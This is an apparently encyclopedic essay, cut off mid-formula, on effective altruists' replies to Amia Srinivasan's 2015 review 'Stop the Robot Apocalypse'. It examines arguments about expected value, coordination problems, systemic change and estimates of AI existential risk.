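# Effective altruist replies to Amia Srinivasan's "Stop the Robot Apocalypse"

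## What Srinivasan's essay argued and who replied

Effective altruism is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with the money and time people give to help others. Two of its founders, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, pledged as graduate students to give away most of their future earnings (anything above £20,000 for MacAskill and £18,000 for Ord). In 2009 they started Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give at least 10 per cent of their income and advises them where to send it. In 2011 MacAskill started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and in August 2015 he published *Doing Good Better*, a book explaining the movement's ideas to a general audience.

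Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a long review of MacAskill's book, appeared in the 24 September 2015 issue of the London Review of Books, a British literary and political magazine. Srinivasan, a philosopher who became Oxford's Chichele Professor of Social and Political Theory in 2020, had a lengthy discussion with MacAskill before she published it. The essay criticises effective altruism from the political left, but at least a third of it is patient exposition, and the objections make little sense without that part.

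### How effective altruists calculate

MacAskill compares good deeds mostly by using the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction: 0.5 for a year with untreated AIDS, 0.9 for a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs, 0.4 for a year of blindness. Suppose the drugs lift a 40-year-old patient from 0.5 to 0.9 for five years and then give her five extra years at 0.9. The gain is (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5), or 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 gains 0.6 × 50, or 30 QALYs, so by this measure it does more good. Srinivasan has doubts about the inputs, which come from what people say about their own lives. Dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis guess 0.39. Perhaps dialysis is less bad than it looks, or the patients have forgotten how much better life was without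 it.

Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of something, as opposed to the average good done per unit. Although the average doctor in a rich country helps to save many lives, one more doctor there saves few, because the existing doctors already do most of the life-saving work. MacAskill estimates that one more doctor in a very poor country does about a hundred times as much good as one more in Britain.

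The apparent case for a medical career in a poor country is weaker once you consider the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if you had not acted. Srinivasan imagines a doctor who saves 300 lives over a 40-year career in the developing world (10,950 QALYs, at 36.5 per life). If that doctor had stayed away, someone else would probably have taken the post and saved most of the same people. If the doctor instead went into finance and gave $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets, the donations would total $2 million over 40 years. MacAskill estimates that the foundation saves a life for every $3,400, so the money would save around 580 people.

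Comparing 300 lives with 580 understates the case for finance, because the 300 includes people a replacement doctor would have saved. If that doctor would have saved, for illustration, 250 of them (Srinivasan writes only "most"), the first doctor's own contribution is 50. The donor's own contribution is nearly all of the 580, provided that whoever else might have taken the finance job would have kept the salary.

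MacAskill once used the same reasoning to defend taking harmful jobs, arguing that if you turn down a job at a bank, another banker will do the damage anyway. He compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews. By 2015 he and 80,000 Hours had conceded that the counterfactuals were harder to judge than they had thought, since a new recruit to banking probably raises the number of bankers. By then MacAskill also no longer recommended the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm.

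### The objections

Srinivasan makes at least six objections and doesn't always distinguish them. It helps to consider them separately, because a good answer to one may not answer the others.

One of Srinivasan's objections is that uncertain figures make effective altruists' calculations useless for political questions. Effective altruists rank their options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. MacAskill did this even for a career in Parliament, when advising an Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics. He took the historical odds of a politically ambitious student on that course becoming an MP (one in thirty), made some conservative guesses about the resources an MP controls, and estimated the expected value of her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how the calculation would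 work for a would-be anti-capitalist revolutionary, who would have to put a value and a probability on an "unrecognisably different world". She argues that the more uncertain the inputs are, the less useful the calculation is, and that effective altruists end up relying on common sense like everybody else, which is enough to know that American prisons need fixing.

Srinivasan's prison example makes her case look a little stronger than it is. We may well know by common sense that prisons need fixing, but MacAskill wants the model to help decide whether prisons or bed nets should get the next pound, which common sense doesn't settle. Her point about the inputs still holds, because the comparison requires figures that she thinks nobody has.

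She is more worried that the method can give its users the conclusions they want, as she thinks it does with AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Because the future might contain a vast number of people, even a minute reduction in such a risk can count for more than saving lives today. Srinivasan relies on the journalist Dylan Matthews's report that talk of existential risks dominated much of an effective altruist conference at Google's California headquarters in the summer of 2015. She writes that the risk effective altruists most like to worry about is artificial intelligence taking over the world. She notes that Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who all made their fortunes in technology, fund research on existential risk, and she asks who would not want to believe that their own work mattered so much. Her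 argument about motive is a reason to double-check the calculations, but it doesn't identify an error in them.

Later writers most often quoted Srinivasan's political charge, that effective altruism has been, "so far at least", a conservative movement. She says that MacAskill does not address what she calls the deep sources of global misery, among them international trade and finance, debt, nationalism, war and the exploitation of labour, and that effective altruism does not try to understand how power works "except to better align itself with it". As part of her evidence, she notes that MacAskill describes giving as a 99-per-cent-off sale and uses the word "oppression" once in his book. Philosophers call her charge the institutional critique, which holds that effective altruists wrongly neglect the institutions that cause poverty and other harms. MacAskill's vocabulary is weak evidence for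 it, as Srinivasan half concedes when she remarks that a gloomier book would have inspired fewer donations. His failure to discuss the causes of misery is better evidence, at least against the book. She has less evidence against the movement, because she herself reports that some of its members had taken up political advocacy on factory farming and immigration.

Srinivasan also asks how much effective altruism demands. The question goes back to Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence and Morality" (1972), which compares a Westerner who buys luxuries instead of giving to the poor with someone who walks past a drowning child to keep his clothes clean. If the comparison holds, buying a second pair of shoes may be morally unacceptable. MacAskill suggests that people start by giving 10 per cent of their income, and he allows them a "cushy lifestyle" if they donate a lot. Srinivasan argues that if effective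 altruists must do the most good they can, they must overhaul their daily lives, but if they need only try to make things better, every decent person already agrees with them and it is hard to see what new moral insight they offer.

Her claim about decent people drew a reply in *Review of "Doing Good Better"*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. One poster wrote that people do not agree on what "better" means and that every great moral advance had opponents. The poster generally favoured effective altruism but raised this as a further difficulty for it, since a movement that looks for causes with the widest support may simply be choosing the least offensive ones.

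Her fifth objection is that MacAskill mistakes an impersonal standpoint for the moral one, which would be a problem even if every figure in his book were exact. Suppose you can spend a few hours consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. She argues that a strict utilitarian calculation favours the money. A milder effective altruist would let you stay with your friend as long as you did enough good elsewhere, but Srinivasan thinks this is wrong too. In her view, you should stay because it is your friend who is in distress, however much or little you have donated.

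Srinivasan presses the point with a story from MacAskill's book. He visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, a debilitating injury, and hugged some of the patients. He later decided not to give to the foundation that supports the hospital, because it was arbitrary that he had seen this problem up close rather than another. Srinivasan replies that it is just as arbitrary which friends and family we have, and that the arbitrariness takes on a different meaning once a person's commitments have grown around it. MacAskill is trying to adopt what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", an impartial standpoint from which nobody's interests count for more than anyone else's. Srinivasan suggests that we might have to judge that standpoint by ordinary notions such as kindness and responsibility, rather than the other way round, as MacAskill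 expects.

Srinivasan's last objection is that effective altruism is individualistic. When effective altruists work out what one more doctor or one more donation would achieve, they take everybody else's behaviour as fixed. Srinivasan infers that they treat the individual, and not the community, class or state, as the proper object of moral theory. She gives no worked example, but a strike illustrates the point. A worker who walks out alone loses a day's pay and changes nothing, so by the marginal calculation each worker should stay at work, even though they might have won by striking together. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which people would do better by acting together than by each choosing the best act while taking the others' conduct as fixed. The objection is easy to confuse with the complaint about conservatism, but it is more fundamental, because a movement could study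 power diligently and still advise its members one at a time.

Srinivasan's wish for philosophers to look past particular people to classes and states is in some tension with her case of the bereaved friend, where she defends the ties that a particular person happens to have. A person can hold both views, but a reader whom she persuades about friendship has no reason yet to accept her politics.

### What she granted

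Srinivasan concedes that effective altruism is in principle open to systemic change, meaning change to laws, institutions or the economic system, as opposed to direct help for individuals. She writes that there is "no principled reason" why effective altruists should share the outlook of the benevolent capitalist. Because they want to do the most good, they might end up supporting anti-capitalist revolution. They could include justice, dignity or self-determination in their calculations alongside health, and somebody could take a lucrative job to fund radical causes, as Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx. Critics who reply that effective altruism is open to systemic change are therefore repeating a point she has already made. Her complaint is about what effective altruists actually do, and whether their method would ever lead them to do otherwise.

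Srinivasan also concedes that MacAskill's cheerful style works, and offers her own giving as evidence. Halfway through the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity he recommends that gives cash without conditions to poor households in Uganda and Kenya.

### The replies

The essay was online by 16 September 2015, when the philosopher Brian Leiter quoted its conclusion on his blog, Leiter Reports. In that post, *More on "effective altruism"…*, he added a one-line comment calling the movement "a pernicious reactionary distraction". People friendlier to effective altruism, or at least to markets, replied soon afterwards, and the exchange was still going eight years later.

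- Soon after publication, 2015: a supporter goes through the review extract by extract on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site.
- 22 September 2015: the blogger Scott Alexander posts *Beware Systemic Change* on Slate Star Codex, warning against political campaigning.
- September 2015: the economist Tyler Cowen recommends the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Left-wing critique of effective altruism* as well written, though "not my view", and links to Alexander.
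- Undated, shortly after Alexander's post: LessWrong users discuss whether people agree on what makes things better, and whether altruists should prefer causes that nobody opposes.
- 8 October 2015: the London Review of Books prints a letter from Rajith Dissanayake doubting the effectiveness of bed nets.
- 5 November 2015: MacAskill's own letter appears in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2015).
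- 2016: the philosopher Jeff McMahan defends the movement against its academic critics in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*.
- 2023: Srinivasan writes the foreword to a collection of critical essays, *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, and philosophers respond.

MacAskill's letter is the closest thing to a direct reply from the author under review, but it is not very direct. It addresses two correspondents, Dissanayake and Yannis Gourtsoyannis, who had both written about particular charities. H.E. Knox's *index to Volume 37* (2015) lists letters about the review only in the issues of 8 October and 5 November.

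In a Leiter Reports post of 24 October 2015, Leiter quoted at length a letter from a doctor he did not name. The doctor is almost certainly Gourtsoyannis, because MacAskill objects to the word "debunked", which the doctor had used. The doctor disputed a claim that Srinivasan had repeated from the book as one of its pleasing surprises, that deworming Kenyan schoolchildren does more for their education than extra textbooks or teachers. He wrote that the claim rested almost entirely on one study, published by Miguel and Kremer in 2004, which Aiken, Davey and colleagues had since debunked. He argued that education improves through a decent, well-resourced school system, and that talk of a miracle pill suits international health officials who are content to leave inequalities of wealth and power alone.

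MacAskill cites a survey in the *Malaria Journal*, which found that people used fewer than 1 per cent of bed nets for anything other than preventing malaria. He grants that Aiken and colleagues found coding errors in the original deworming study. He argues that these errors affect the estimated benefit to untreated pupils at schools between 3 and 6 kilometres away, and do not directly undermine the finding on attendance. In any case, the argument for deworming rests mainly on what the children earn later in life.

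This is a fair defence of deworming as a use of money, but a weaker defence of the sentence the doctor attacked, because a child can attend school more often without learning more, and earnings are separate from both. MacAskill does not address the point about school systems. Leiter had already dismissed the dispute over "debunked" as quibbling and said that none of it affected that point.

The letter does not mention any of Srinivasan's six objections. MacAskill may have published a longer reply to the essay, but none has been found.

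## The Effective Altruism Forum's reply on expected value and AI risk

Benjamin Todd, who had founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, wrote the extract-by-extract reply. GreaterWrong, which republishes the forum's posts, lists the thread under Todd's name, dated 21 September 2015. Todd called Srinivasan's essay some of the most thoughtful outside criticism he had seen in some time. He admitted that his gut response was defensive, and asked other members what they could learn from the essay.

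Todd answered several of the objections in a sentence or two each. On how much effective altruism demands, he replied that its members try to do the most good they can with a significant part of their resources, in practice more than 10 per cent. This is a real third option between doing the most good possible and merely doing some, but it leaves open why the line should fall at 10 per cent. One commenter had always understood the movement to demand more. In the case of the bereaved friend, Todd doubted that effective altruists had to go off and earn money, since they don't aim to devote themselves entirely to helping others. Srinivasan had already considered and rejected that answer.

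He conceded more on the charge of conservatism. He agreed that members should watch for a bias towards the political status quo, and that many of them had considered too few causes. He wrote that others had looked at trade, debt and nationalism, but had usually passed them over because they seemed less tractable or less neglected than the alternatives. He also pointed out that naming nationalism as a problem is far from knowing what to do about it.

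One commenter cautioned that even evaluating radical political change could make the movement look communist and put off people whose money and influence it needed. Although it was only one comment, it illustrates well Srinivasan's remark that effective altruists study power to align themselves with it.

### When to work for systemic change

Todd's main reply was that you should work to change a system if V × P is greater than the value of your next best option, where V is the value of the changed system and P is the probability that you bring the change about if you try. When he restated the rule in the 2016 80,000 Hours article *The value of coordination*, he defined P more carefully as the increase in probability that your work produces. The difference matters because some reforms will happen whether or not you help.

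As an invented example, suppose a successful campaign would add 100 million years of healthy life, and your next best option would add 10,000. If your work raises the campaign's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, joining adds 100,000 expected healthy years, so under the rule you should join. At 1 in 100,000, joining adds only 1,000, and you should choose the other option. The two are equal at 1 in 10,000, and the rule is weak because few campaigners could tell whether their own effect is above or below that.

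Srinivasan complained that such figures are guesses, and no one in the thread really answers this. Todd called it a good point but replied that effective altruism's contribution could still be substantial, even if it was smaller than it first looked. As evidence, he cited the changes that members had made to their lives. But those changes mostly concerned donations and careers, and Srinivasan was asking about politics. By 2016 Todd was writing that P is very hard to estimate directly.

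Scott Alexander had published a better defence the month before, in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He cited an 80,000 Hours estimate that an average doctor adds about 4 QALYs a year by treating patients, while donating a tenth of the doctor's $150,000 salary to an effective charity could add 300. The first figure is very uncertain, but even multiplied by fifty it is smaller than the second. Guesses do little harm when every believable guess leads to the same decision. This defence covers many of MacAskill's comparisons, but not the would-be revolutionary's decision, because believable guesses about the invented campaign lead to opposite choices.

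Todd was unsure what Srinivasan's remarks about individualism meant, and he offered four readings:

1. Effective altruists never notice how valuable a changed system would be, because they think only about what individuals can do. Todd thought that most of them were simply unsure of the value. Attempts to design new political and economic systems had a poor record, as he saw it, and marginal changes looked more tractable. He allowed that there might be some bias in this.
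2. V × P is hard to calculate, so effective altruists retreat to comfortable options that leave the political system alone. Todd disagreed, because they had shown themselves unusually willing to back unlikely but very valuable outcomes, such as preventing an existential catastrophe.
3. Working for systemic change does little good in expectation, but it is right for reasons that have nothing to do with consequences. Todd gave no separate answer.
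4. Working for change does little good for each person who considers it alone, but everyone would do better if they could coordinate. Todd said that this reading, if true, would be the most worrying for the movement.

The third reading deserved an answer, because Srinivasan says in the same essay that what you do with your life matters, not only what results from it. A rule about expected value can't settle whether she is right, since she disputes whether expected value is the right test.

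### Coordination

In the comments, a contributor who appears to be Todd agreed that the essay identified little for members to change, then took this back because the coordination problem needed more thought. He returned to the problem in the appendix to 80,000 Hours' 2016 article, where he named Srinivasan and distinguished two situations that her objection might describe.

The first is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but only rabbits alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stag feeds ten people and one hunter's rabbits feed two, and that both hunters care only about how many people eat. If both hunt the stag, ten people eat. If both hunt rabbits, four do. If they split up, only two do, because the lone stag hunter catches nothing. A hunter who expects the other to hunt rabbits should therefore hunt rabbits too, so two people with the same aim can end up feeding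 four people instead of ten.

The second is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. *Doing good together*, Todd's 2018 article for 80,000 Hours, uses the standard story of two bank robbers in separate cells. If both stay silent, they go free with half a million dollars each. If only one informs, he keeps the whole million and his partner gets ten years in prison. If both inform, they get five years each.

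People with identical aims can't be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben rank every outcome in the same order, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both start by cooperating and Ann switches to defecting, the outcome improves for her, and so for Ben too. When Ben then switches, it improves again for both. Both therefore prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation.

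People with different aims can be in one even if they are all completely unselfish. A later post on the forum, about free-riding among altruists, gave the example of a utilitarian and an environmentalist with $1,000 each. Both value work on climate change, but the utilitarian values AI safety research 50 per cent more, and the environmentalist values nature conservation 50 per cent more. Neither places any value on the other's preferred cause. The table gives the value of each outcome, counting a dollar spent on climate change as 1, with the utilitarian's valuation first.

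| | Environmentalist funds climate work | Environmentalist funds conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian funds climate work | 2,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 and 2,500 |
| Utilitarian funds AI safety | 2,500 and 1,000 | 1,500 and 1,500 |

Each donor does better by funding their own favourite cause, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1,500 each instead of the 2,000 they could have had. The post's author concluded that effective altruists who look for neglected causes are often free-riding on the people who fund everything else. One commenter replied that the result depends on the numbers. If each donor thinks their favourite cause is ten times as valuable as climate work, they get 10,000 each by funding their favourites and miss no better outcome.

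If each striking worker in Srinivasan's example cares only about his own pay, he wants the others to strike while he keeps earning, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the workers all care equally about everyone's pay, that dilemma disappears, but they may still be stuck in a stag hunt because a lone walkout achieves nothing. So a movement made up entirely of impartial altruists could have the problem she described.

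In 2016 Todd thought that stag hunts were rare in practice, because people who can talk to each other will agree to hunt the stag. He worried that effective altruists might not know the stag existed, and he recommended more research into large-scale changes. This makes coordination sound too easy, because talking helps only if each person comes to believe that the others will turn up. 80,000 Hours was making that point itself by 2018, under the name of common knowledge. A large part of a union organiser's job is creating that shared belief among thousands of strangers.

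Todd also conceded in 2018 that effective altruism can easily encourage a "single-player" mindset, in which people treat everyone else's actions as fixed. This comes close to accepting Srinivasan's premise. He named climate change and nuclear war as coordination failures between countries, but most of his advice was about how members of a community with shared aims could divide jobs and donations among themselves. In 2016 he had written that society-wide prisoner's dilemmas probably existed, and that it was unclear how bad they were or whether anybody could do much about them.

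### The defence of AI safety work

Srinivasan's suspicion that people in technology liked AI risk because it flattered them came largely from Dylan Matthews's article about the 2015 conference. In a passage quoted in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems* (2015), Matthews wrote that people with computer science degrees had convinced one another that research in their own field would do the most to save the world.

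Todd replied that this got the history wrong. He said the people around the Centre for Effective Altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell had started out working on global poverty (and, in GiveWell's case, American education). Hardly any of them had a background in computer science, and they had come to support AI safety research over several years of engaging with the arguments. This is good evidence about the organisers, but weaker evidence about the conference attendees or the donors Srinivasan named.

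A commenter found a plainer mistake. Srinivasan wrote that effective altruists' favoured solution was "to invest more money in AI research", and that their logic led to spending more on computers. They wanted to fund AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems rather than make them more capable. This distinction already appears in the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes of a May 2015 conversation with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had popularised the idea of existential risk. The notes include a section on areas where more research capacity might increase the risk, and a warning against AI researchers rebranding their existing work as safety research.

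The same commenter objected that Srinivasan had attacked the people who held the belief rather than the belief itself. The commenter said that Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were not AI researchers, and that people who had made fortunes from technology might be expected to be optimistic about it. Another contributor added that concern about AI safety could go against the technology industry's interests.

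They were right that a flattering belief can still be true. But motives matter more when the evidence consists mostly of people's own estimates. You can check a proof without asking who wrote it, but when someone guesses the probability of a catastrophe, you have some reason to ask what answer he would like.

### Checking the sum

Srinivasan illustrated the case for reducing existential risk with a calculation. Bostrom had estimated that the future could contain 10^52 human lives if people settle other star systems and learn to run human minds on computers. (The magazine's website prints this as "1052", without the superscript.) She wrote that if Bostrom's estimate had a 1 per cent chance of being correct, reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people.

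A hundred billion times a billion is 10^20 lives. The figures actually give

10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives,

which is ten billion times as many. The slip was not originally hers. Matthews had quoted Bostrom making the same comparison in almost the same words, and the likely source is Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Correcting it doesn't help Bostrom's critics or his defenders much, since anyone who accepts the argument at 10^20 will accept it at 10^30, and anyone who finds it absurd will find it more so.

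Bostrom also gave a more modest version, without space travel or digital minds. Thorstad quotes and then criticises it in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom assumes that the future holds 10^16 lives and correctly calculates that reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is worth 100 million (10^8) of them.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates of this kind are inflated, and he begins with cumulative risk. Bostrom got his figure of 10^16 future lives by supposing that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. For all those people to live, humanity must survive this century and the next ten million. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, it must face an average extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Someone who thinks the present risk is high, and that later centuries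 will be about as dangerous, can't also count on 10^16 future lives.

### Tiny probabilities

No one in the Forum thread answers Srinivasan's worry that a minute chance of affecting a vast future would outweigh any help to living people. If anything, Todd gave more reason for it, since in answering the second reading he cited the movement's preference for unlikely, high-value outcomes as a point in its favour.

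Alexander did reply, but to Matthews and five weeks before the thread. Matthews had argued that nobody could know whether giving $1,000 to an AI risk charity cuts the odds of doom by about 10^-17 or about 10^-66 (by Alexander's count of the zeroes). With 10^52 lives at stake, the donation would be brilliant in the first case and worthless in the second.

In the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander answered that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66. To show how small it is, he imagined an AI researcher about to switch on a dangerous machine. In the second before he does, a tornado sucks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row, and the 2016 presidential election has ended in a tie between Trump and Sanders. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for all this and got 10^-65, so anyone who gives the donation a 10^-66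 chance of working must think this story is ten times more likely.

He is right about 10^-66, but ruling it out doesn't establish any other number. It also doesn't answer the objection that you could use this logic to defend just about anything, which Matthews put most simply in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reproduces. If 10^52 lives are at stake, almost any figure that isn't ridiculous will favour the donation, so the calculation hardly tests whether the charity is any good.

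Alexander agreed that the argument, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is weak, but said that the AI risk movement didn't depend on it or use it very often. Matthews reported that it was the common response he heard at the conference. Both may be right, since people in conversation often give a worse argument than the one that persuaded them.

Alexander also pointed out that the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike is far higher than 10^-66, so Matthews would have to worry about asteroids if not about AI. This confuses the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that one donor averts it, which is what Matthews's figures described. Estimating the donor's probability requires at least three numbers: how likely the catastrophe is, how much of that risk a given amount of work would remove, and how much of that work the donor's money pays for.

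Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, that a billion dollars of safety research would remove a tenth of that risk, and that every dollar contributes equally. A gift of $1,000 then lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million. With 8 billion people now alive, that saves 80 expected lives, against about 0.3 from bed nets at MacAskill's price of $3,400 a life. This calculation counts no future people, which supports Alexander's claim that the case for AI safety does not depend on Pascal's mugging. But if the billion dollars would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the gift saves 0.08 expected lives, fewer than bed nets would. Srinivasan's objection about guesses applies to the estimate of how much risk the research would remove at least as well as it does to political campaigns.

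The first number is also hard to estimate. In a forum post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel) observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He wrote that it can be reasonable to put the chance of disaster at around 10 per cent when first hearing of a possible threat to human survival. Astronomers can revise such a guess about asteroids by counting them, but no similar count is possible for hostile superintelligences.

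Matthews has since changed his mind about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that he was obviously wrong in 2015 to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist, and that he now gives much more weight to the people who took it seriously. He can check some of their later forecasts. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion.

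This counts against Srinivasan's joke about a robot apocalypse, and against the suggestion that only self-regard could lead anyone to take AI so seriously. It gives much less support to the calculation she attacked. A forecast of investment is not an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and even with an exact figure for that risk in 2026, we would not know how much of it a $1,000 donation could have removed in 2015. Matthews himself says his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not failing to share anyone's exact assessment of its dangers.

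His examples also make it harder to separate safety research from AI research. He singles out two people he met at the conference: Chris Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, then working on a philosophy PhD, who became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Askell's route into the field supports Todd's point that the believers were not all computer scientists. But Srinivasan's sentence about investing in AI research, though wrong about what effective altruists wanted in 2015, better describes what some of them went on to do, because Anthropic builds powerful AI systems as well as studying their safety.

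## Scott Alexander's reply on systemic change

In July 2015, two months before Srinivasan's essay appeared, Robert Wiblin, who worked on research at 80,000 Hours, answered the complaint that effective altruists ignore politics. In "Effective Altruists Love Systemic Change", he argued that people who want to do the most good have no reason to rule out legal or political reform, and he listed some who were already working on it. Open Philanthropy was funding work on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy. The website OpenBorders.info promoted far more migration from poor countries to rich ones. Giving What We Can had met people in the British government to discuss aid, and animal charities were lobbying for better welfare laws. Wiblin also named reforms he would like to see, including a price on greenhouse gas emissions, a crackdown on illicit money leaving poor countries, and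 rules to stop banks from passing their risks on to governments.

Some of those reforms concern international finance, which Srinivasan counts among the deep sources of misery that MacAskill does not address. The list is decent evidence against her picture of the movement, although much of it is research and meetings. Wiblin admitted that 80,000 Hours had not yet done enough research to confidently recommend political careers over all the alternatives. He also wrote that effective altruists are usually not revolutionaries, and that in his reading of history, sudden and dramatic change usually leads to worse results than gradual improvement.

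In *Beware Systemic Change*, a Slate Star Codex post of 22 September, Alexander quotes Srinivasan on the anti-capitalist revolutionary and on the movement's conservatism. He believes the leaders who say they love systemic change, but he personally worries a lot about pursuing it. Wiblin had denied that effective altruists neglect politics, whereas Alexander thinks they have good reason to keep their distance from it.

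### Causes with opponents

Alexander divides causes by whether anyone opposes them. He calls healing the sick "man versus nature" because everyone wants it done, so if some people remain sick, the obstacle is a shortage of resources. He calls raising the minimum wage "man versus man" because many people oppose it, and they have so far been at least as strong as its supporters. His warning against systemic change applies only to the second kind of cause.

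Alexander's definition leaves out much of what Wiblin had in mind. He thinks people of all parties dislike corporate welfare, and that it survives because too few of them organise against it. Abolishing it would change laws and institutions but would not count as systemic change in his sense. He also doubts that Srinivasan would count a larger foreign aid budget as systemic change. A reader could accept his whole warning and still campaign to abolish corporate welfare and increase foreign aid.

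The line between contested and uncontested causes is also hard to draw. Alexander treats cutting carbon emissions as more or less uncontested, because even the Koch brothers, American industrialists who funded opposition to climate laws, would not mind if a private donor paid for scrubbers on every smokestack. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong objected that a policy isn't uncontested just because people would accept it if it had no downsides. Almost anything passes that test. Few employers would mind a private donor topping up their workers' wages, yet the minimum wage is Alexander's main example of a contested cause.

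Another commenter asked about "ag-gag" laws, which stop activists from exposing cruelty on factory farms. The commenter thought Alexander's argument proved too much, because campaigning to repeal these laws is political but hadn't turned people against effective altruism. Alexander replied that only a few special interests strongly opposed repeal. A reader in the same thread then wrote that the discussion had made the laws more appealing, because repeal looked like the first step in a campaign against eating meat. Carl Shulman added that even charity becomes a contest once donors publicly urge others to move their money from one cause to another.

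Alexander counted AI risk among the causes without opponents, since people who find it silly are happy to let others work on it. That was plausible for research in 2015, but AI regulation now has opponents. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two rival networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend without limit, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate. OpenAI's president and investors funded one network. The other, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it supports tighter regulation.

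### Alice and Bob

Most of Part I is a dialogue between Bob, who distrusts political work, and Alice, who defends it. Bob imagines that in the 2016 presidential election, some effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans. Neither party gains an advantage, and the $20 million could have saved about 5,900 people at MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 a life. Bob would prefer a general norm against spending on such contests, which would keep the balance between the parties the same and free the money for the sick and hungry.

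One reader suggested that donors on opposite sides could pair off and both send their money to bed nets instead. Alexander answered that he had proposed this before and thought some people had tried it without success. Another reader warned that a donor who cares most about global poverty could pose as a keen partisan and trick a real partisan into giving up a political donation for nothing.

Alice doubts that the donations would cancel out. Effective altruists tend to be highly educated and to think alike, so most of their money would go to one side. She points out that half of Americans are creationists, but expects fewer than 5 per cent of effective altruists are.

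Bob says that they may then all choose the wrong side. If they are right only half the time, the good and the harm will cancel out over many issues. Alice replies that they would study the evidence and work only on the questions where they were most certain, rather than choosing at random. Bob says that stock pickers do the same and don't get rich, because share prices already reflect everybody else's research. He argues that to expect better results in politics merely because you use evidence, you would have to believe that other people aren't trying.

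Bob's comparison leaves out much of what makes share prices accurate. Investors who misjudge a company lose money and have less to invest next time, whereas voters who misjudge a trade policy lose almost nothing and have just as many votes at the next election. We should therefore expect more uncorrected errors in politics than in the stock market, but effective altruists won't necessarily be the ones to spot them.

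A commenter called Alejandro thought Bob's reasoning, applied consistently, would keep people from holding interesting opinions on any subject where respectable people disagree, including their own field of expertise. Alexander replied that he didn't know how to reconcile trusting one's own analysis with the poor record of other people who had trusted theirs. He said this confusion was "basic to the piece".

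Bob also suspects that people who like numbers will favour whichever side's benefits are easier to count. They can estimate the distress of gay couples who cannot marry, he says, but cannot easily measure the long-term effects that conservatives fear from changing marriage. Srinivasan also thinks that effective altruists' calculations work badly for politics. She concludes that they should rely less on the calculations, while Bob concludes that they should stay out of politics and buy bed nets.

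### Engels and the historical record

Bob argues that clever, well-meaning people often choose badly. He says that nearly all the educated, pro-science people of the 1920s admired the Soviet Union, and that they supported eugenics too. His main example is Friedrich Engels's support for Karl Marx, which Srinivasan had cited to show that someone might earn money for a radical cause. Wiblin had also cited it, and guessed that Engels did more harm than good.

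Bob is much harsher. He calls Engels an utterly brilliant donor because Engels found the most influential thinker of his time and paid for work that led to revolutions in a dozen countries. But he says the result was "global mass murder without any lasting positive change". If Engels counts as an effective altruist, Bob argues, the movement's net contribution to history is spectacularly negative. He thinks one Engels cancels out the good done by hundreds of people making modest improvements.

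This is an awkward example for Srinivasan, because it shows that a donor can succeed completely in funding radical change and still make things worse. But Bob holds Engels responsible for everything that followed, without asking what would have happened otherwise, as effective altruists do about doctors and bankers. One commenter doubted that the world would have escaped communism, or upheavals like it, if Marx had never written his books, and compared Bob's argument to refusing to save a baby in case it grows up to be Hitler. Another replied that, given the history of sudden revolutions, nobody could call a bloodbath unpredictable. That history is a good reason to fear revolutions, but it is little help in judging reforms such as the minimum wage.

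A few disasters also can't establish the average value of political action. Suppose a campaign has a probability p of doing an amount of good B, and otherwise does an amount of harm H. Its expected value is

pB − (1 − p)H.

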